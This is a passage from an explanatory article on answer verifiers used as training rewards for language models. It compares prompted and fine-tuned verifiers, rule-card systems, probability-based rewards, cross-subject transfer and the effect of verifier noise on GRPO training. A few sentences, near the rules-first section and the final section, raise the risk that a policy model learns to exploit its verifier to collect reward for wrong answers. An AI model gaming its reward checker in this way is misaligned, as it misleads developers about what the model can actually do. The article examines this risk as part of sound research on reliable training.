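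The test doesn't show that fine-tuning is useless. CompassVerifier is based on Qwen2.5, which is older than Qwen3, so part of the gap may come from the base models. GPT-OSS-120B also judged some answers it had written itself. With only 168 items, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 91% to 98% for GPT-OSS-120B and from about 87% to 95% for the largest CompassVerifier.

Running such a model on every response takes a lot of computing resources. In the Principia training runs, the policy model wrote 32 responses to each problem, so one pass through the 248,748 problems needs almost 8 million verdicts. At 200 tokens per verdict, that would be 1.6 billion tokens. GPT-OSS-120B uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computation per token than the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier. But all of its roughly 120 billion parameters must fit in GPU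 memory throughout the run. GPT-OSS-20B looks like a good compromise, since it is about a sixth of the size and made only one more mistake than GPT-OSS-120B.

### Correcting mistakes without changing weights

A prompted model still needs criteria for which differences from the reference answer matter, such as when to accept 1 + 3.14 for 1 + π. A fine-tuned verifier stores these criteria in its weights, where nobody can read or edit them. Zhao and colleagues' AutoVerifier writes them down as "rule cards" and leaves the model unchanged.

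The process starts with 5,000 labelled examples. GPT-5.4-Mini, an OpenAI model, judges them, and the software groups its mistakes by type. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then drafts a card with a rule for each recurring mistake. The card specifies when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to abstain. It also lists examples that support the rule and similar-looking ones where the rule would be wrong.

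One card came from a question about corn genetics. The reference was AaCCRr and the response was AaCCrr. Capital and small letters stand for different versions of a gene, so the response is wrong. A program that converts everything to lower case before comparing would accept it. The new rule extracts the genotype from both answers without changing the case, and rejects the response if the two differ. The rule abstains if the reference genotype appears anywhere in the response.

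Before a rule becomes code, the software replays it on the labelled examples and rejects it if it produces even one wrong verdict of its own. Only 20 of 200 saved candidates passed these checks. Without the replay on the full set, 51 would have passed and introduced 17 errors. A rule that needs judgement becomes extra guidance in the prompt instead. For 1 + 3.14, code could apply a tolerance where the question clearly asks for a decimal, but questions with unclear wording would have to go to the model.

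After ten rounds, Zhao and colleagues froze the rules and tested the system on four benchmarks, including Zheng and colleagues' science test, SCI-VerifyBench. The code runs first, and GPT-5.4-Mini judges the responses on which every rule abstains. In the last column, the best earlier verifier is CoSineVerifier with Python on the first three benchmarks and SCI-Verifier on the fourth.

| Accuracy | Benchmark's own prompt | AutoVerifier's prompt | AutoVerifier's prompt and code | Best earlier verifier |
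|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 96.30% | 96.20% | 96.75% | 96.60% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 90.29% | 90.49% | 92.43% | 91.90% |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 86.76% | 86.80% | 89.92% | 89.70% |
| VerifierBench | 90.77% | 91.66% | 93.11% | 93.01% |
| Average | 91.03% | 91.29% | 93.05% | |

Zhao and colleagues' method leads earlier verifiers by 0.10 to 0.53 points, which could be chance, although they claim a large margin. The gain from the code is better supported, because the model and the prompt stayed the same. The code's rules settled 2,665 of the 8,295 responses (32%) and prevented 149 mistakes that the prompted model would have made. None of their verdicts contradicted a benchmark label. A set of generic rules for matching numbers and option letters did worse, settling only 502 responses and introducing 15 new errors.

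The rules also helped a small open model. When Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4-Mini with Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 89.3% with the prompt alone and 91.6% with AutoVerifier's code. Comparing Qwen3-4B with the 4-billion-parameter version of CoSineVerifier, which Feng and colleagues trained, gives a rough idea of what fine-tuning adds. With Python, CoSineVerifier beats the prompted Qwen3-4B by 1.2 points on VerifyBench, 1.5 on VerifyBench-Hard and 6.1 on SCI-VerifyBench. With AutoVerifier's code, Qwen3-4B almost matches CoSineVerifier on VerifyBench, beats it on VerifyBench-Hard and trails it by 3.3 points on SCI-VerifyBench. Scientific answers often need calculations and unit conversions, so Python may explain much of the remaining gap.

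AutoVerifier avoids training but still needs labelled examples. It uses 5,000, which is fewer than any of the published training-set sizes in the last section, but some of them come from xVerify's training set, so other people had already done part of the work. The recorded working sessions used 6.97 billion tokens, mostly repeated input that OpenAI bills at a lower rate. At standard prices, these tokens would cost about $770 with GPT-5.4-Mini and $5,100 with GPT-5.5. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy model with AutoVerifier as the reward.

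### Using the policy model's own probabilities

A method called VeriFree needs neither a verifier nor labelled verdicts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, have the policy model write its reasoning z for question x. The software then puts the reference answer a where the model's own answer would go, and computes how likely the model was to write it:

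$$R = \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$$

Suppose that, after a piece of reasoning about the square with a missing corner, the policy model would write the reference answer a² − 4 with probability 0.6, the equivalent (a + 2)(a − 2) with probability 0.3 and the wrong answer (a − 2)² with probability 0.1. Exact match would give this reasoning a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives it 0.6 every time. The average is the same, but the reward no longer depends on which answer the model happens to write, so the updates are less noisy. An accurate verifier would accept both correct forms and give an average of 0.9, whereas VeriFree, like exact match, gives no credit for the correct form that differs from the reference.

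The update has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[R\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z\mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part makes reasoning that leads to the reference more likely. The second part trains the model to write the reference after that reasoning, and R scales this training down when the reasoning is poor. Two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO, apply the second part without scaling it down. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference is 6, they still train the model to write 6. Zhou and colleagues suspect this encourages answers that don't follow from the reasoning.

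In the VeriFree paper's own tests, VeriFree did about as well as a trained verifier. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's accuracy rose from 33.3% to 46.9% with VeriFree and to 47.0% with the verifier.

Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), from Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, tries to give credit for other phrasings. It takes the answer b that the policy model wrote and asks how likely the reference is after solutions that could have led to b. With M sampled solutions z₁ to z_M, the reward is

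$$\rho(b,a)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(b\mid x,z_j)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(b\mid x,z_j)}$$

This is an average of the reference's probabilities, weighted toward the solutions that make b likely. The table shows the calculation for two invented solutions, one sound and one faulty.

| Final answer | Probability after sound solution | Probability after faulty solution | Exact match | CER |
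|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² − 4 (the reference) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.529 |
| (a + 2)(a − 2) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.475 |
| (a − 2)² | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.156 |

For (a + 2)(a − 2), the reward is (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.475. The factored form gets nearly as much reward as the reference because the same solution tends to produce both. But CER only redistributes the reward. Its average over the answers the policy model would write is 0.35, the same as for exact match, while an accurate verifier would average 0.55. Xiao and colleagues prove that CER and exact match always have the same average. Training with CER can still turn out differently from training with exact match, because the software treats each reward as a fixed number when it computes the update.

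CER also gives wrong answers some credit. One training question asked how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The correct answer, 14, got 0.752, while 13 got 0.313 and 94 got 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a graded signal that reflects how close 13 is to 14. But 13 is wrong in a counting problem, and a good verifier would give it no reward. The method makes more sense for a question such as "Is quantum physics deterministic?", where the reference was "No" and 16 responses contained ten different wordings of the same answer, all of which got a positive reward.

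Xiao and colleagues compared these rewards on a general dataset of 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and a dataset of 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores over four mathematics tests and two general ones. The times are for training the smaller model on the general dataset with four H100 GPUs.

| Reward | General data, 4B | General data, 8B | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Time |
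|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 | 45.2 h |
| Rules | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 54.7 h |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 58.7 h |
| General-verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 | 57.5 h |
| CER, 16 solutions | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 | 67.4 h |
| Average of rules and CER | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 | Not given |

CER beat general-verifier in all four settings, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Some of that lead comes from extra computation. With 16 solutions per question, the software may compute up to 272 probabilities for each question, although it can skip repeated answers. With four solutions, CER took 55.6 hours and scored 48.0, only 0.3 points above general-verifier. These times are rough guides, because rules took 9.5 hours longer than exact match and the policy models may have written responses of different lengths.

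VeriFree did worse in Xiao and colleagues' tests than in Zhou and colleagues'. On general data it scored below exact match, although the two methods have the same expected reward. Xiao and colleagues ran VeriFree as a baseline with their own settings, so the tuning may have favoured CER. The results still make it hard to claim that VeriFree reliably replaces a trained verifier.

The probability of a reference answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.00003. *RLPR* (2025) avoids this by averaging the token probabilities, which gives 0.9 in both cases. But then a solution that gets one sign wrong in a 100-token formula might lose only about 0.01.

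Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, point out that VeriFree and RLPR were tested with answers of around 10 words. They tried RLPR on open-ended requests, using complete replies from GPT-4o-mini as references. With RLPR, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 27.5 over five benchmarks, compared with 28.8 with a preference-trained reward model and 26.7 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples. Their own method, which checks for key words and style, reached 31.1. So RLPR still worked with long references, but it had little advantage over fine-tuning on them.

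RLPR's reward separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well in general subjects. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a roughly 90% chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for rules. They also note that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and that adding equivalent answers to the references helped VeriFree only slightly.

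Methods that avoid training a verifier might work poorly with a weak policy model, though the evidence so far doesn't show this. If the policy model can't solve a question, it gives the reference answer a low probability after everything it writes. Rewards of 0.001 and 0.002 may then differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, yet GRPO's rescaling would turn them into −1 and +1. RLPR filters out questions whose rewards vary too little. CER also relies on the policy model to recognise which answers belong together. However, VeriFree matched the trained verifier with a policy model of only 1.7 billion parameters, and CER's lead on general data was larger for the 4B model than for the 8B one.

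### Rules first, then a model

Developers who keep a verifier can still call it less often by checking answers with rules first and passing only the rejected ones to the model. Rules with a recall of 93% reject 7% of right answers. If the model accepts 62% of these, as Huang and colleagues' own small verifier did on average, combined recall rises to 97%.

The scheme saves little when the policy model is weak. If only 100 of 1,000 responses are right and the same rules accept no wrong answers, the rules settle 93 responses and the judging model has to check the other 907. The scheme also doesn't reduce the judging model's false positives, because every wrong answer that the rules reject still reaches it.

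According to Gupta and Joshi, calling TinyV's 1.5-billion-parameter verifier after each rejection raised the policy model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and the time per training step by only 6%. Huang and colleagues' version raised the score slightly less and added about a quarter to training time. The length of the verifier's output could explain much of the difference in added time. These figures don't measure how well the scheme holds up if the policy model learns to exploit the verifier.

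A variant that uses less compute sends only about 10% of the rejections to a small verifier. It uses the results to estimate how often the rules reject right answers, then adjusts the training updates to compensate. When researchers deliberately made a rule reject right answers in certain formats, the adjustment raised the policy model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, corrections of this kind gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over rules alone. The adjustment relies on the average error rate, so it can't restore credit to the specific right answers that the rules rejected.

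AutoVerifier saves model calls in another way, because its rules can reject answers as well as accept them. Of the 2,665 responses the rules settled, 989 were wrong answers, handled without a call to the model. In a training run where most responses are wrong, rules that can safely reject answers would save many more calls than rules that can only accept them.

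## Does a verifier trained on one subject judge another correctly?

Training a verifier is easier to justify if it can serve many subjects. Suppose a developer has trained one on algebra answers such as a² − 4 and now wants to use it on chemistry questions with a new policy model. The change of subject could cause errors, because the verifier may not recognize NaCl and sodium chloride as the same substance. The answer format could also cause errors if the verifier has only compared single expressions and now has to check a list of six products in order. The new policy model could cause errors too, if it writes thousands of tokens of self-correction before its answer where the old one wrote four lines.

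Most published tests change all of these at once. Static tests still support some conclusions, especially when they include models without the training in question.

### A mathematics verifier tested on four sciences

*VerifyBench: A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Reasoning Verifiers Across Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers across subjects. Yan and colleagues have a separate benchmark also called VerifyBench, and the two get mixed up. Zheng and colleagues, for example, credit each benchmark to the other team.

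The benchmark has 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote one response to each question, averaging 4,553 tokens. Two annotators labelled every response and a third person reviewed the labels.

One of the verifiers they tested, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, is a useful case because Huang and colleagues trained it on mathematics alone. The table shows accuracy when the verifiers were given the full response and could generate up to about 4,000 tokens. The last row is calculated from the published percentages.

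| | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 76.2% | 88.8% | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| General-verifier | 68.8% | 94.3% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 79.4% | 92.4% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| xVerify-9B-C | 82.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, not fine-tuned to verify | 64.7% | 91.8% | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, not fine-tuned to verify | 85.4% | 97.0% | 92.6% | 84.3% |
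| Share of responses that are right | 36% | 88% | 34% | 45% |

R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was least accurate in mathematics, the only subject it was trained on. If its training had failed to transfer, it would have done worse in the other subjects. A more likely explanation is that the mathematics items are harder to judge. All nine general models that Li and colleagues tested in this setting, none fine-tuned to verify answers, also had their lowest accuracy in either mathematics or biology.

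Accuracy makes the subjects look more different than they are, because the share of right responses varies so much between them. Li and colleagues publish only the overall split between right and wrong responses, but the split in physics can be estimated from recall, the fraction of right responses that a verifier accepts. The physics recall figures are all consistent with 876 right responses out of about 997. A verifier that accepted everything would therefore score 88% in physics, almost the same as R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, but only 36% in mathematics.

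By these inferred counts, 52% of the responses are right overall, while the paper states 45%. Nearly all the biology scores fit 249 responses instead of the roughly 1,000 that the paper describes, so the biology results are less certain than the others.

A fairer measure averages the verifier's accuracy on right responses and its accuracy on wrong ones. Any verifier that ignores the response scores 50%, whatever the share of right responses. The next table compares the mathematics verifier with a larger model from the same DeepSeek family that was not trained as a verifier.

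| Average of accuracy on right and on wrong responses | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 77% | 86% | 82% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67% | 75% | 78% | 75% |
| Difference in percentage points | 10 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

The mathematics verifier is ahead in all four subjects, by as much in physics as in mathematics but by less in chemistry and biology. This would make sense if answer format matters more than subject, since physics answers are mostly numbers and formulas, while many chemistry and biology answers are names. The figures are rough, though, because physics has only about 121 wrong responses and the comparison model isn't the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues started from.

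Li and colleagues conclude that verifiers have inherent limits in generalising across domains. In their results, accuracy differs between subjects, but this is evidence of poor transfer only if accuracy is lower on subjects missing from the training data. The only verifier in the table trained on a single subject is not less accurate on the subjects it wasn't trained on.

xVerify points the same way. Chen and colleagues trained it on 43,204 examples, of which 15,838 were in their mathematics category and none came from a dataset devoted to chemistry. Chemistry appears mainly as multiple-choice questions within general exam collections. Yet xVerify-9B-C scored 96.2% on free-form chemistry answers and 82.8% in mathematics.

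Its errors in mathematics are mostly false negatives. The 3B and 8B versions of xVerify accepted only 57% and 56% of the right mathematics answers, against 96% or more in chemistry. (The recall figures for the 0.5B and 9B versions appear in each other's rows in one of the paper's tables, so they are not safe to compare.)

Fine-tuning can also improve judgement in a subject that the training data barely covers in that format. xVerify-0.5B-I, built on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, scored 87.1% in biology. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is 64 times as large but not fine-tuned to verify, scored 62.3%. Fine-tuning probably taught the small model how to judge answers rather than more biology. However, Li and colleagues gave every model xVerify's prompt, which favours xVerify.

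The prompt may also explain general-verifier's poor results. Huang and colleagues found it the more accurate of the two small reasoning verifiers on mathematics, and its training data covers physics and chemistry. But in Li and colleagues' test, it trailed the mathematics-only verifier in every subject except physics, where a verifier that accepts nearly every answer scores well.

### Physics is easy on one test and hard on another

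Subjects don't rank in even roughly the same order of difficulty across benchmarks, as they should if their difficulty were fixed. SCI-VerifyBench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 500 items each in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science questions, with about equal numbers of right and wrong responses. All 18 models they tested, including the ones they trained, did worst in physics.

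| Accuracy on SCI-VerifyBench | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 72.8% | 55.6% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 83.0% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 77.4% | 67.6% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 82.8% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5, not fine-tuned to verify | 82.6% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% |

The difference from Li and colleagues' benchmark comes at least partly from how each team chose its items. Zheng and colleagues favoured responses on which five language models disagreed, and 150 of the 500 items in each field contain rewritten answers. Zheng's team attributes the low scores in mathematics and physics to steps such as factorisation and Taylor expansion, which replaces a function with a sum of powers. A physics test with mostly plain numerical answers would be much easier.

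GPT-5's scores can serve as a rough measure of how difficult each field is. CompassVerifier-32B scores 5 to 8 points below GPT-5 in every field, so it has no marked weakness in any one subject. xVerify-8B scores 5 to 10 points below GPT-5 in four fields but 19 points below it in physics, where it does little better than guessing.

A lack of physics in training is unlikely to be the cause, because Chen and colleagues' mathematics category includes physics problems. xVerify gives its verdict in a single token, while GPT-5 wrote 385 tokens on average and CompassVerifier-32B wrote 212. In any subject, a one-token verifier could misjudge an answer that takes several lines of algebra to check.

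Zheng and colleagues take the differences between fields as a reason to tailor verifiers to each discipline. Their results support this only weakly. GPT-5's results also differ between fields, though it wasn't tailored to any of them, and SCI-Verifier-8B, a single model trained on all five fields, had the best overall score. A physics-only verifier might do better still, but they did not train one.

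Liu and colleagues divide their VerifierBench into mathematics, general reasoning, knowledge and science. They report results for RM-7B, which Su and colleagues trained on exam questions, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it started from. Comparing the two shows how much that training helped in each category.

| Accuracy on VerifierBench | Mathematics | General reasoning | Knowledge | Science |
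|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.0% | 58.9% | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| RM-7B | 71.2% | 80.9% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| Gain from training | 18.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| xVerify-8B-I | 64.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% | 88.7% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 79.4% | 89.9% | 92.8% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 95.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned to verify | 63.9% | 78.7% | 79.8% | 83.2% |

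RM-7B gained about 20 points in every category. The general reasoning category includes puzzles unlike the exam questions RM-7B was trained on, and the gain there was at least as large as in science. This is some of the best evidence that a verifier learns a skill that carries over to other material.

The size of the gain should be treated with some caution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 58%, no better than a model that rejects everything, because roughly six in ten responses in VerifierBench count as wrong. It had to give its verdict without reasoning first, and part of RM-7B's gain probably came from learning to do this at all. RM-7B also trained on dozens of subjects, so its results don't show how a verifier trained on a single subject would do.

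All the trained verifiers in the table score lowest in mathematics, although all of them had mathematical examples in their training data. GPT-4o's scores follow the same order, which suggests that the mathematics items are harder. Without this context, xVerify's scores of 64.3% in mathematics and 88.7% in science could be mistaken for a science verifier's failure to transfer to mathematics.

### An experiment that varies the training subject

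None of these comparisons uses copies of one base model, each trained on a different subject and tested on all the subjects. Li and colleagues tested verifiers that were already trained and that differ in size, teacher, prompt and amount of data as well as training subject. Low accuracy in chemistry could therefore come from a lack of chemistry training, hard items or an unsuitable base model.

The experiment would be modest. With four subjects, it needs four fine-tuned copies and the untrained model, all tested on the same items. Let A(s, t) be the accuracy on subject t after training on subject s, and A(0, t) the accuracy of the untrained model. The share of the possible gain that carries over from s to t is

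$$T(s \to t) = \frac{A(s,t) - A(0,t)}{A(t,t) - A(0,t)}$$

Suppose the untrained model scores 70% in chemistry. Training on chemistry raises this to 90%, and training on mathematics raises it to 85%. The ratio of these gains, T, is 15/20, or 0.75, so mathematics training improves the chemistry score three quarters as much as chemistry training does. The difficulty of the chemistry items affects all three scores, so it mostly cancels out. Training a separate verifier for each subject would be justified if T were near zero but wasteful if it were near one.

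The copies would need equal numbers of labels, responses from the same policy models and a similar mix of answer formats. Otherwise, a low T from mathematics to biology could just mean that one set has formulas and the other has phrases. Zheng and colleagues' training set has about 14,000 examples from five fields. If the fields are about equal in size, each has about 2,800 examples, which might be enough for a first attempt.

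Huang and colleagues had a verifier trained only on mathematics, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, and a labelled test on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. But their published static results on that test cover only rule-based verifiers. Scoring R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and its base model on the same responses would test one case of transfer from mathematics to other subjects.

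### New answer formats and longer responses

Answer format seems to cause larger failures than subject. Liu and colleagues sorted the answers in VerifierBench into seven types, including multiple-choice options, formulas, answers with several parts, and sequences. They report F1, which combines precision P and recall R in one figure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Most models did well on multiple-choice questions, which are common in training data. On sequences, which have to match element by element, none of the similarly sized models compared with CompassVerifier-7B reached an F1 of 40%. CompassVerifier-7B did better on every answer type, and its training set included examples written specifically for long sequences. Unfamiliarity with sequences can't be the only problem, because general models struggled with them too.

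GPT-5 scored below 50% on the rewritten mathematics and physics answers in SCI-VerifyBench, which shows that putting an answer in a new form can make a strong model misjudge it, even in a subject the model usually handles well. The two SCI-Verifier models scored much higher, but they had been trained on data that Zheng and colleagues built with the same rewriting method. It's unclear whether they learned to handle unfamiliar notation in general or just the kinds of rewriting that this method produces.

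Their results on other teams' benchmarks suggest that they learned more than the rewriting method. SCI-Verifier-8B scored 93.0% on VerifierBench, which includes puzzles and trivia, and 90.3% on the hard set of Yan and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 91.8% and 90.4%, and CompassVerifier-32B scored 89.9% and 88.3%. On these tests, CompassVerifier-32B gave its verdict in one token while SCI-Verifier-8B wrote several hundred, so some of the difference between the two may come from reasoning rather than better training data.

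The length of the input matters for some verifiers. Li and colleagues ran each verifier once on the extracted final answer and once on the full response. xVerify, which was trained on full responses, was slightly more accurate when given the full response. With verdicts limited to eight tokens, the 9B version's accuracy rose from 89.1% to 91.0%.

R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which was trained on extracted answers, accepted 94.0% of correct answers when given only the final answer and 86.4% when given the full response. A verifier's recall can therefore drop even within the same subject if it is given longer text than it was trained on. Extracting the answer first would avoid this loss but could introduce extraction errors.

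A short output limit can stop a verifier from working. With a maximum of eight tokens, general-verifier and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B gave no valid verdicts, because both write out their reasoning first. This result doesn't measure how well they judge answers, but a developer who moves such a verifier to faster software with a short output limit would get useless rewards.

Changing only the prompt can also lower accuracy. On Yan and colleagues' hard set, Zheng and colleagues replaced their prompt with a version of xVerify's, and the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general model, fell from 88.7% to 75.4%. CompassVerifier-32B lost 3.6 points and SCI-Verifier-8B lost 0.6. An unfamiliar prompt can therefore lower a model's accuracy by more than many of the differences between subjects in the tables above.

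### Responses from unfamiliar models

Chen and colleagues built a separate generalisation set for xVerify, with 6,468 examples from seven datasets that were not in its training data. Four of the 19 models that wrote the responses were also new to xVerify (QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and two small Llama models).

Every version of xVerify stayed above 95% overall accuracy. The table compares three sizes with GPT-4o, which had no training on either set.

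| | Overall accuracy, test set | Overall accuracy, generalisation set | Mathematics F1, test set | Mathematics F1, generalisation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 96.9% | 95.5% | 93.7% | 80.0% |
| xVerify-7B-I | 97.5% | 96.4% | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-14B-Ia | 97.2% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 96.4% | 96.2% | 95.3% | 87.9% |

GPT-4o also lost 7.4 points in mathematics, which makes the fall there less alarming. Part of the reason for the fall is that fewer answers are right. The published scores imply that 20% to 24% of the mathematics responses in the generalisation set are right, compared with a little over 40% in the test set. When fewer responses are right, wrongly accepting the same share of incorrect ones lowers precision, and therefore F1.

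The smallest xVerify lost 13.7 points, 6.3 more than GPT-4o, which suggests a real weakness on new mathematics questions. The 14-billion-parameter version lost only 5.5 points. Chen and colleagues also found that overall accuracy fell less in larger models.

The set is a mild test of transfer. Only 19% of its responses come from the four new models, and the main results combine these with responses from models seen in training. The question types are the same as in training, and some of the new datasets closely resemble ones xVerify trained on. MMLU-Redux, for example, consists of re-checked questions from MMLU, which was in the training data.

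Tests from other teams are harder. xVerify-0.5B-I's score fell by 1.3 points between Chen and colleagues' two sets, but it was 17 points lower on VerifierBench and 19 points lower on Yan and colleagues' hard set than on Chen and colleagues' test set. Liu and colleagues, who ran both tests, let xVerify use its own prompt on the hard set, so an unfamiliar prompt can't explain the lower score there. Both benchmarks are weighted toward difficult cases, and a verifier that rejected every answer would score 70.9% on the hard set.

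The table gives results from Liu and colleagues for several trained verifiers on that hard set, with each verifier's own prompt.

| Verifier | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 77.9% |
| RM-7B | 82.4% |
| xVerify-8B-I | 83.2% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 87.4% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, not fine-tuned to verify | 81.8% |

CompassVerifier did almost as well here as on its own benchmark, and even its smallest version beat DeepSeek-V3, the much larger model that supplied most of its labels. This is reasonable evidence that CompassVerifier transfers to another team's questions and responses, though it can't show which of the two was harder to adapt to.

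The mathematics tests by Huang and colleagues are a better check on the policy model. They used responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that Math-Verify had not accepted. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was trained on responses from the same model to questions from DeepScaleR, one of the four datasets in the test. General-verifier was trained on Gemini's responses.

General-verifier still had higher precision and recall on all four datasets. On DeepScaleR, it accepted 80% of the correct answers, while R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which was trained on that dataset, accepted 58%. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B even did better on MATH and ORZ-Math than on DeepScaleR. Training on the policy model's style and on questions from the same source evidently mattered less than other differences between the two verifiers, such as their base models and the range of their training data.

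### Does the reference answer make transfer easier?

A verifier with a reference should transfer well between subjects because it only has to compare answers, not solve the question. Comparing two short answers is similar in law and medicine, even though solving the questions is not.

Reward models that score each step of a solution without a reference should have more difficulty judging a new subject. Training on algebra can teach such a model to check that an equation stays balanced, but this won't help it judge whether a lawyer has applied the right statute. These models also have trouble with long texts, even in familiar subjects. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which process reward models did poorly at finding errors in long responses from reasoning models.

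Yan and colleagues found that reference answers play an important role in verification, which supports the claim that judging is easier with a reference. Testing the further claim that the benefit of training also transfers better with a reference would require training reward models with and without references on mathematics, then having them judge the same responses in other subjects.

Checking an answer against a reference still requires subject knowledge. Li and colleagues accept systematic and common names in chemistry; technical, everyday and Latin terms in biology; and valid unit conversions in physics. A verifier that hasn't learned a species' Latin name can't distinguish a synonym from a mistake. People have the same difficulty, and Chen and colleagues let annotators pass items from unfamiliar fields to someone better qualified.

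So far, even small models seem to have enough knowledge to judge short scientific answers. In Li and colleagues' chemistry test, xVerify-0.5B-I scored only 1.5 points below the 9B version, although a model with half a billion parameters must contain much less knowledge of chemistry. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, the gap should be wider. Missing knowledge might still cause errors on answers with rare compounds or specialised legal terms.

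The argument also depends on references being short and definite. Liu and colleagues left proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers with unclear tolerances out of VerifierBench. If the reference is a paragraph of legal reasoning, the verifier has to judge which points are essential, whether a missing exception matters and whether a different argument could also be right. This requires much of the knowledge that a short reference makes unnecessary, and high accuracy on chemical names is a poor guide to how well the verifier will do.

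## Does a verifier that passes tests also work as a training reward?

The tests in the last section used fixed sets of responses. During training, the policy model changes with every update and moves towards whatever the verifier accepts, including responses it accepts by mistake. The harm from these mistakes depends largely on whether the policy model can learn to cause them.

### Random errors slow learning down

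The earlier formula for the average reward assumed that a verifier misjudges right and wrong responses equally often. Suppose instead that errors are still random but that the two kinds have different rates. If A is the policy model's true accuracy, as before, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, the expected reward is

$$J = \text{recall}\cdot A + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-A) = (\text{recall}-\text{FPR})\,A + \text{FPR}$$

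The invented verifier in the first section has a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 40/700, or 0.057. When the policy model's accuracy is 30%, J = 0.743 × 0.30 + 0.057 = 0.28. If accuracy rises to 40%, J rises to 0.354, so a 10-point gain in accuracy increases the reward by 7.4 points. The signal is weaker but, as with symmetric errors, keeps its direction. The constant term, 0.057, does not affect training with RLOO or GRPO, because both subtract an average reward.

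Youden's index, Y, is recall minus FPR. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that under GRPO, the average advantage of right responses exceeds that of wrong ones by Y/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, σ is 0.45 and the difference is 1.65. A perfect verifier would give 2.18, so dividing by σ does little to make up for the verifier's errors.

In their model, the share of wrong responses, w, changes at the rate

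$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{Y}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If Y is positive, w falls towards zero, however noisy the verifier. If Y is zero, the policy model drifts, and if Y is negative, it gets worse. The factor (1 − w)² means that a policy model that never writes a right response learns nothing, even from a perfect verifier.

False negatives also slow the last stage of learning. When nearly all responses are right, a perfect verifier gives nearly equal rewards, so their standard deviation σ is small, and GRPO's division by σ amplifies the few that differ. False negatives keep the rewards varied, so σ stays large. In the model, ten times as much training then cuts the remaining wrong responses by a factor of about 10, compared with 100 under a perfect verifier.

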